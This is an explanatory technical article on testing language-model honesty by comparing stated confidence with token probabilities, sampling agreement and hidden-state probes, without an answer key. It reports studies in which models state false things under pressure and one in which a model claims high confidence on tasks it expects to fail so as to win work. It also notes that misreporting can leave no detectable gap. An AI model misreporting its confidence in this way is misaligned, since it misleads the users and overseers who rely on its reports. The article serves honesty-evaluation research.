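# Comparing a language model's internal and stated confidence to check its honesty without an answer key

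## What separates an honest report of uncertainty from an accurate one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a user asks how sure it is of an answer, it will give a number ("85%") or a label ("fairly confident"), which is its stated confidence. The model produces this reply the same way it produces the answer, and that process doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence matches what the model's internal computation indicates about the answer.

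Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by measuring the model instead of asking it, which may offer a way to test its honesty. If a model states 90% confidence but the measurements indicate 50%, it may be misreporting its uncertainty. An observer can notice this mismatch without knowing whether the answer was right, so the test would be useful for economic forecasts, open research questions and anything else without an answer key. Whether the test works depends on what the measurements capture and what else could cause a mismatch.

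Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. The model computes these probabilities through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each token. These lists, called hidden states, can hold information that never reaches the output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at the line break just after an answer. The confidence the model then stated rose or fell with the change.

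A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further, on example conversations and ratings of its replies, until it behaves as an assistant. It is then called a post-trained (or instruction-tuned) model. This later training changes how replies come across, and it may reward a confident tone.

An internal reading is any confidence measure that researchers take from the model other than its stated confidence. Three are common. Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that mean the same thing. Probe confidence is the output of a small classifier or regression that researchers train on the model's hidden states. The gap is stated confidence minus an internal reading for the same answer, so it is positive when stated confidence is higher than the reading.

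### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A model is perfectly calibrated if Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. For example, predictions made at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time on average (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*). The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. It is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* and found an average error of 0.287 for the stated confidence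 of instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for that of base models.

Unlike calibration, discrimination measures how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of the score's scale. A model that states 51% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Measuring either property requires an answer key.

Faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence, and it can be measured without an answer key. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give a formula for it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They first score an assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to it based only on the reply's wording. They then sample 20 more answers to the same question and take the share that do not contradict the assertion as the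 model's confidence in it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two numbers, averaged over the assertions in the reply. If a model says flatly that a politician was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 further answers give another year, decisiveness is about 1 and confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is about 0.6. A mild hedge would have raised that score, but it would have lowered the score if all 20 samples had agreed on 1961.

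Scoring words instead of numbers requires deciding what the words mean. A model might use "perhaps" consistently, but in a way that no human would. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for this by averaging a model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given phrase. Across 13 models, including GPT-5, the average for a phrase was fairly stable within one kind of task but drifted between tasks. So even when judged by a model's own usage, its hedging phrases do not seem to express a consistent level of confidence across tasks.

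Yona and colleagues give two reasons for caring about faithfulness as well as calibration. The first is that calibration requires a model to tell its true answers from its false ones, and hedging matters most where models are bad at this. A model that cannot tell them apart would have to hedge everything equally, which would not help users. The second is a thought experiment about a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy channels in its training data and is very confident of it. A calibrated reply would hedge the claim heavily ("I think so, but I'm really not sure"). The user would be better off with that hedge, but it would misrepresent the model's confidence.

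### Honesty as a relation between statement and internal state

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and will not misrepresent any internal state. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model's beliefs are true. They also point out that a calibrated model can still be dishonest in a way, because it could imitate a calibrated individual without sharing that individual's beliefs. For example, a model might give a diagnosis 70% confidence because a good doctor would say 70%. If its diagnoses also match the doctor's, its stated confidence will be as well calibrated as the doctor's, regardless of its internal confidence.

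Their experiment shows how training could produce something similar, although they interpret it more optimistically. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledge that such a label can be wrong for a particular question. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that learned these labels perfectly would state low confidence in that answer even if its internal confidence were high, so its stated confidence would be calibrated across the problem type but unfaithful on that question.

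Lin and colleagues nonetheless think it unlikely that the trained GPT-3 misrepresented its confidence. Its calibration carried over moderately well to problem types outside its training, and its strengths in arithmetic are so unlike a person's that copying human confidence would not have worked. This is a decent argument that the model wasn't imitating a person, but a weaker one against cruder ways of getting a good score. A fixed probability carries no information about any particular answer, yet a baseline that gave every answer the same probability was better calibrated than the trained model on multiplication and division. The baseline missed the true accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average, while the trained model missed by 19.0. On problems with several correct answers, the trained model did better, missing by 16.4 points compared with the baseline's 31.1.

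Researchers do not always distinguish honesty from calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) evaluates honesty by calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its actual ability, as measured by correctness. Li and colleagues use two criteria for honesty, self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (conveying it faithfully), so a model can fail their standard because it does not know its limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model Claude should behave, uses the word "calibrated" to cover both having uncertainty that fits the evidence and not conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

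In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy for plain factual claims, a distinction the confidence literature often blurs. They ask a model a question neutrally several times to establish what it believes, and separately give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false. They measure honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so using accuracy as a stand-in for honesty would have tended to favour the less honest models.

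Ren and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if it is intended to make someone believe it. Misreporting confidence is a broader category because it doesn't require intent. A model misreports its confidence when the confidence it states differs from its own estimate because something else shaped the report, such as an instruction or a habitual tone that raters rewarded.

### Four cases

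Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and neither its internal confidence nor its stated confidence varies from one answer to the next. Assume for now that the internal figure is the model's real estimate.

| Case | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Stated minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and calibrated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful, miscalibrated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
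| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Calibrated, not faithful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |

The first model gets 60% of its answers right, and its internal and stated confidence are both 0.6, so its report is honest and accurate. The second model, trained on conspiracy channels, has internal and stated confidence of 0.9 but gets only half its answers right. Its report is honest, but a user who relies on it will be wrong half the time. The third model also gets half its answers right, and its internal confidence is 0.5, but it states 0.9. This is presumably what most people have in mind when they worry about misreported confidence.

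The 0.5/0.9/0.9 model states a confidence of 0.9, which matches its accuracy, but its internal confidence is only 0.5. Imitation could produce this mismatch, as could training that corrects the stated number against an answer key without changing the internal one. Users can rely on the stated number, but only while the source it was learned from still matches the model's accuracy. If the model is given questions that the doctor it imitates can answer but it can't, its stated confidence will stay high while its answers get worse.

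A calibration test compares stated confidence with accuracy, so it passes both the model whose internal confidence, stated confidence and accuracy are all 0.6 and the model whose values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Comparing internal with stated confidence passes the two models where they match, including one that is miscalibrated. It flags both models that state 0.9 when their internal confidence is 0.5, even though one of them is right 90% of the time.

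There is some evidence that honesty and accuracy don't always go together in real models either. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets. For each model, they correlated the faithfulness of its wording with two measures of how badly its sampling-based confidence was calibrated. Half of the 32 correlations were between -0.25 and 0.25. All but one of the rest were positive, meaning that wording was more faithful where internal confidence was a worse guide to the truth. They also tried methods designed to improve calibration. One method, which prompts the model to go through relevant facts and reflect before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21 on one set of trivia questions, and left every model they tried it on below 0.3. Temperature scaling, which rescales probabilities, changed the scores by less than 0.1.

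### Measuring without an answer key

If a model answers 100 open questions and states 90% confidence in each answer, the transcript is the same whether 90 of the answers are right or none are. Any method that uses only the transcript must therefore give the same estimate of calibration error in both cases, although the true error is 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second. That estimate must be off by at least 0.45 in at least one of them.

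*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a general version of this. Under its less restrictive assumptions, the worst-case error of any estimator that works without labels is at least one half, on a scale from 0 to 1. Running more evaluations or using a more capable language model as judge does not help. The result also covers methods that sample repeated answers and count how many agree. Twenty matching answers show that a model is consistent, but all twenty may be wrong. In the paper's test of three models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, confidence had almost no correlation with the size of the calibration error, which fits the theory.

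Comparing a model's stated confidence with an internal reading doesn't require an answer key, because both numbers come from the model. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether either number is accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who measured both calibration and the agreement between readings, write that "Neither measurement enables the other."

Disagreement between a model's internal and stated confidence can still give a little information about accuracy. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call two models' predictions mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. The same condition can apply to one model's internal and stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 0.9 on every answer and its internal confidence is always 0.5, the two fail the condition, because the same answers cannot be right both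 90% and 50% of the time. At least one of the figures is miscalibrated, but finding out which requires labels.

A gap between a model's internal and stated confidence on individual answers does not show that either is miscalibrated. Suppose a model always states 0.5, while its internal confidence is 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.1 on the other half. The two differ by 0.4 on every answer. If the answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and those at 0.1 are right 10% of the time, then overall accuracy is 50% and both measures are perfectly calibrated. The model would still be withholding almost all of its internal information about which answers to trust.

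### What the check assumes

To treat a gap as evidence of misreporting, and the lack of one as evidence of honesty, one has to assume three things.

1. The internal reading tracks the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. Each of the available readings is a stand-in for that estimate. Lin and colleagues note that token probabilities express uncertainty about wording: if a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even though the model is sure of the claim. Kumaran and colleagues found that the hidden states behind stated confidence held information that token probabilities lacked, so in some cases the stated number may be the better guide. The choice of reading matters as well. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used three estimators of internal confidence and got diverging pictures of how faithful the models were.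 Where a reading misses the model's estimate, a perfectly honest model can show a gap.

2. A sincere model would report that estimate. It might report something else in good faith. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Its conclusion is that stated confidence mostly expresses readiness to commit, and that token probabilities, once calibrated, stay closer to correctness. If so, a gap may only mean that the two numbers answer different questions.

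3. A misreporting model changes the report and leaves the internal reading alone. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, could guarantee something like this by handing a language model its true chance of success; with an incentive to win work, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail. Outside such a set-up nobody holds the internal figure fixed. Whatever pushes the stated number up may push up the token probabilities and the repeated answers as well, and then a model can misreport and show no gap at all.

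## Measuring token probability, sampling agreement and stated confidence on the same answer

Suppose a model answers a trivia question with a two-token name, giving the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.8. A researcher asks the same question ten more times and gets the same name seven times. When asked how sure it is, the model states 95%. These figures all concern the model's confidence in the same name, but they measure different things, so they can differ without any dishonesty.

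### Token confidence

Token confidence is easiest to define for multiple-choice questions. The researcher labels the options with letters and reads the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token. The model computes a raw score zₖ for each letter k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the listed options:

P(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

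T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. The token confidence is P(k) for the letter the model chose.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tests as long as the prompt listed the lettered options before it answered. Its calibration got much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". With ordinary options, a model only has to compare them with one another, so P(k) can be high for a bad answer if the other options are worse.

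Their post-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature T to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this lowers a token confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. Choosing T requires an answer key, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also fits T on a separate set of questions. The gap between stated confidence and rescaled token confidence therefore depends partly on how often the model was right on those other questions.

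For a free-text answer with token probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ is the probability of writing exactly that sequence. In the example it is 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer (ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35), so researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives √0.72, or about 0.85. The arithmetic mean, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, is also 0.85 here, but the two means differ more when one token is improbable. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is about 0.55 and the geometric mean is about 0.31.

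Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the part of the answer that matters. If nineteen tokens of a sentence have probability 0.99 and the twentieth, a year, has 0.1, the geometric mean is still 0.88. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that adjusting for length has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

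### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. The model first answers a question. The researcher then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probabilities of the two letters:

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The main effect of adding examples of judged answers was better calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

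P(True) comes from the token probabilities of the model's reply to a question about its own answer. It is therefore closer to stated confidence than to the other measures, and if the model tends to vouch for its answers, that could raise both. A method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses token probabilities but is close to stated confidence. Just before the model writes the first decimal of its confidence, the method takes the probability P(d) of each digit d and computes Σ P(d)(d/10 + 0.05). A model split evenly between 7 and 9 would score 0.85. The score is a finer version of the stated number, so it can't serve as an independent check on it.

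### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

In the example, seven of the ten further answers mean the same as the original, so sampling agreement is 0.7. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.89 for the underlying share. Some methods instead use the share of the most common answer. If the original answer appears in two of ten samples and a different answer appears in six, these methods give 0.6, which is the share of the different answer.

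Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, with another language model as the judge. They then compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over meanings:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled sequences that share a meaning, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. A discrete version estimates P(c) as the share of samples with meaning c, so it needs only the sampled text.

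If all ten answers agree, the discrete entropy is 0. If seven agree and the other three share a second meaning, it is 0.61. If those three all differ, it is 0.94. Sampling agreement is 0.7 in the last two cases. Entropy measures how spread out the answers to a question are, not confidence in one of them, and it doesn't run from 0 to 1, so subtracting it from a stated probability makes no sense.

Semantic entropy is nonetheless a good warning of errors. Farquhar and colleagues measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Over 30 model-task combinations, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. Semantic entropy depends on how answers are grouped by meaning. In one case, the method treated "1998"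 and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so registered uncertainty where there was probably none. By design, it also misses errors that a model makes consistently.

### What each number is a probability of

| Measure | Value in the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.72 | Chance of writing exactly these tokens after this prompt |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | Typical probability per token, not the chance of any event |
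| Sampling agreement | 0.7 | Estimated chance of giving an answer with this meaning again |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | The model's claim about the chance that the answer is correct |

Stated confidence differs from the geometric mean of the token probabilities by 0.10 and from sampling agreement by 0.25. The product of the token probabilities, 0.72, is close to the sampling agreement of seven out of ten. This is expected, because a meaning is at least as probable as any one of its wordings. With the same prompt and T = 1, the true share of samples with this meaning should be at least 0.72, and seven out of ten is well within chance of that.

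Of the three measures, only stated confidence is explicitly about whether the answer is correct. If a researcher asks for any prime number, a model sampled ten times might give ten different correct answers. Its sampling agreement would be 0.1, but it could honestly state 100% confidence in each answer. So sampling agreement makes most sense as an estimate of correctness when a question has a single right answer.

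*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary text-prediction training connects how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is right. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made the change, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

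Their experiments fit this account. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that first reasoned step by step were not. This extends the result of Kadavath and colleagues, who did not expect calibrated probabilities for free-text answers because one meaning has many wordings. Counting differently worded answers with the same meaning together largely solves that problem for base models. In the post-trained models that people use, agreement is a less reliable sign of correctness.

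### Asking for a number

By 2023 the most widely used models were post-trained, and many providers didn't reveal token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated a model's probabilities from the agreement among ten sampled answers, and compared this estimate with the model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for sampling agreement. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated for GPT-4 and Claude 2 as well.

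ChatGPT's error also depended on how it was asked for its confidence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the error was 0.234 when it gave one answer and a probability in the same reply, and 0.340 when it gave the probability in a later turn. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the error to 0.065. When ChatGPT chose from labels such as "likely" and "almost certain", the error was 0.166. The probability for each label came from a survey of 123 people.

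The choice between labels and numbers also matters for an honesty test. Labels bring back the problem of deciding what a model's words mean. Numbers avoid that problem, but they can be uninformative. In one test in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as exactly 100 on a scale from 0 to 100 for more than 98% of questions. On those questions, the gap between its stated and internal confidence varied only because the internal measure did.

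Asking for the answer and the confidence together puts both in one reply, but the request may change the answer and the hidden states behind it. Asking later doesn't change the answer, but the model is then rating a finished text. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked in a new session, where they gave a model its earlier reasoning and told it to look for flaws. In one example, its confidence in a wrong date fell from 75% to 20%. The method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An instruction to find flaws might lower the stated confidence whatever the model's own estimate is, so a neutral question seems better for testing honesty.

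When a model is asked for its confidence matters most if it reasons at length before answering. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the model's estimate before reasoning, P(correct | question), from its estimate afterwards, P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). The first is its chance of solving the problem over all the attempts it might make, and the second is the chance that the answer it reached is right. A model that solves a puzzle half the time might honestly say 50% beforehand and 95% after finding and checking a solution. Only the 95% should be used to measure the gap between internal and stated confidence in that answer.

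### Kim and Kang's test of measurement choices

Researchers who compare token and stated confidence have reached opposite conclusions about which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that measurement choices can produce such disagreements. They require the stated confidence, the token confidence and the correctness label to all refer to the same answer from the model. Researchers can easily break this rule by measuring token confidence on the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. This mistake lowered average token confidence by 0.458 in the prompt that had produced the model's answers.

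They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave a short guess and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then held the guess, the stated probability and the label fixed, and recomputed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities after different prompts. The averages over the 20 settings were:

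| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone, with the reply opening "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Request for only a short guess, with the reply opening "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original request for a guess and a probability, with the reply opening "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons. It separated correct from incorrect answers better than token confidence measured after the bare question, but worse than token confidence measured after the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC after the original prompt in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the prompt must have changed their ranking as well as raising their scores.

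The prompt had a similarly large effect on calibration. Going from the bare question to the original prompt changed the difference between the two calibration errors by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the difference's average size after the bare question, 0.304. Which score was better calibrated switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches too large to be explained by statistical noise.

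Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding the request for a probability raised token confidence somewhat but barely changed the ranking of answers. The short-guess instruction probably matters because a chat model given only the question tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer is unlikely to come first even if the model's confidence in the fact is high.

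The stated confidence did not change, so moving from the bare question to the original prompt lowered the average gap by 0.58 (0.732 minus 0.149). This is a serious problem for the honesty test, because a researcher who used the bare question could conclude that a model greatly overstates its confidence, even though much of the gap came from the choice of prompt.

Kim and Kang recommend reading token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer when a model is scoring its own answers. This seems right for measuring the gap too, because the stated number came from the same reply. But that prompt favours the answer the model gave, because the models had picked their most probable tokens there. That answer scored 0.187 higher on average than the one the same model gave when asked only for a short guess. After the original prompt, average token confidence exceeded accuracy in all 20 settings.

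The other choices had smaller or less consistent effects on the comparison of calibration errors:

- Using the probability of the first token instead of the geometric mean changed it by 0.054 after the bare question and 0.060 after the original prompt.
- Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, changed it by 0.181 after the bare question but only 0.005 after the original prompt.
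- Changing the formula for calibration error changed it by 0.027 at most.

The last two choices concern accuracy, so they don't affect the gap between stated and token confidence. That gap depends on the choice of prompt and the method of combining token probabilities.

The prompt effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, and when the scale ran from 0 to 100. It was weaker in base models, where the original prompt raised AUROC in only 9 of 20 settings. It was also small for four of the five models when they chose among lettered options, so multiple-choice questions may be safer for measuring a gap. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

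They also tested stated confidence by replacing the model's guess with an answer they chose and having the model write only the probability. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. When the models had answered incorrectly, they gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. So stated confidence also depends on wording, and a researcher should have the model rate its answer exactly as it wrote it.

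Tian and colleagues found that post-trained models can state confidence that is better calibrated than estimates from their sampled answers, but this doesn't establish that stated confidence is better in general. In Kim and Kang's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered questions with lettered options without reasoning first. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

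### Long reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long trace of intermediate steps before its answer. The trace usually contains the conclusion already, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning raised token confidence by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong.

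To find out why, they took 3,900 answers that appeared word for word in their traces, masked those mentions, and recomputed token confidence for the same answers. They scored how well token confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The score was 0.141 with the full trace and 0.475 with the answer masked, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210. So token confidence after a long trace mostly measures whether the answer follows from the trace. If the model states 70% and token confidence is 0.99, the negative gap is not evidence that the model is understating its confidence.

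Sampling agreement fared better. On visual mathematics problems, its score rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with reasoning, perhaps because the model reasons afresh for each sample and can reach a different conclusion. Its score fell on a pet breed identification task, where reasoning also made the answers slightly less accurate.

Researchers have tried to get a better measure of confidence from the token probabilities in the reasoning trace. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves out the final answer's tokens because their probabilities can be high even when the reasoning is poor. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages token confidence over overlapping stretches of the trace, then judges the whole trace by its lowest-scoring or final stretch. These scores may help to pick out good traces, but they measure how predictable the reasoning was, not how probable the answer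 is. They may also partly track length, since shorter traces are more often correct. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) investigates this problem.

Reasoning can make stated confidence more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 a set of 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before stating an answer and a confidence. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, stated confidence kept improving even though accuracy did not. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

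They then gave only the reasoning trace to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the answer and its probability. At about 3,400 tokens, the second model's scores had an AUROC of 0.841, close to R1's 0.851. Podolak and Verma conclude that R1 has no internal confidence that it can report directly and that it has to write out the alternatives first.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on particular answers. R1's stated confidence was nearly uninformative without reasoning, but R1 may still have had information about its uncertainty that the number didn't reflect. Either way, a large gap on R1's quick answers may arise because the stated number carries little information.

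More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew, as the models became more confident in wrong answers. These results are compatible with those for R1, because Podolak and Verma used no reasoning as their baseline and measured discrimination. A model can get better at ranking its answers by confidence even if its stated confidence is too high overall.

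### Measuring from outside

Which readings a researcher can take depends on what the developer makes available.

| Access | Readings available |
|---|---|
| Model weights | All of them, including hidden-state probes and the token confidence of any answer after any prompt |
| Text and token probabilities | Token confidence, P(True), sampling agreement, semantic entropy |
| Text only | Sampling agreement, discrete semantic entropy, P(True) estimated from repeated replies |

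Many of the most capable reasoning models fall into the last row, which is why Mei and colleagues used only stated confidence. An outsider can still calculate a gap by sampling. They can also estimate P(True) as Tian and colleagues did, by repeatedly asking the model whether an answer is true and counting how often it says yes, though ten replies give an estimate only in steps of 0.1.

Kim and Kang's rule also applies to sampling. Podolak and Verma computed semantic entropy from ten answers that R1 gave without reasoning. This is reasonable for comparing two ways to detect errors, but it would not give a valid gap between internal confidence and the confidence R1 stated after reasoning, because reasoning changes which answers the model gives. In one comparison, the most common sampled answer was correct 37% of the time and the reasoned answer 55%. To measure the gap, an outsider should let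 the model reason for as long in each sample as it did before the original answer. At 3,400 tokens per trace, ten samples take 34,000 tokens per question.

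## Training a hidden-state probe, and which labels it needs

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also estimate its confidence from its hidden states. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and none is marked as the model's confidence, so researchers train a probe to turn them into a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. What the probability means depends on what they train the probe to predict, and the usual choice requires an answer key.

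### Fitting a linear probe

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The recipe is fairly standard:

1. Have the model answer 1,800 questions, and mark each answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) by comparing it with the reference answer.
2. Choose a token position. Kale asks the model to rate its answer and uses the last token of that request, just before the model states a number.
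3. Save the hidden state h at that token for every eighth layer, since nobody knows in advance which layer will work best.
4. For each layer, fit a list of weights w and a constant b on 972 of the questions.
5. Keep the layer whose probe is best calibrated on another 108.
6. Test that probe on the remaining 720.

The probe's formula is:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If the total for a new answer is 1.1, probe confidence is 0.75. If the model's stated confidence in that answer is 0.95, the gap is 0.20.

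More complex probes don't seem to help much. On factual questions, Kale's linear probes had an expected calibration error of 0.104, compared with 0.331 for a small neural network trained on the same data, which it presumably overfitted. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that in three models of about 7 billion parameters, nearly all of the usable signal was the difference between the average hidden states for hallucinated and correct answers. When they removed that direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance.

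Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) relied on such a shift directly in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then used the difference between the averages as w. About 160 questions were enough for a robust result, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540. The resulting score can rank answers, but subtracting it from a stated confidence is meaningful only after fitting it to a probability scale, which requires more labels.

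The token position affects what the probe measures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so their probe predicts whether the model will succeed. Kale tried positions before and after the answer, and found that the later one lowered calibration error on factual questions from 0.161 to 0.104 and raised AUROC from 0.696 to 0.756. The later position is also the right one for measuring the gap between internal and stated confidence, just as it is for eliciting stated confidence.

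### Choosing what the probe predicts

The label y doesn't have to be correctness on a single attempt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had models attempt each problem K times and used the share of attempts that were right:

ŝ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[attempt k is correct]

Labeling a problem with the model's success rate over many attempts is less noisy than using the result of a single attempt. If a model solves a problem half the time, one attempt gives a label of 0 or 1 by chance, while averaging fifty attempts gives a label near 0.5. The success rate still requires an answer key, and it describes the problem more than any particular answer to it.

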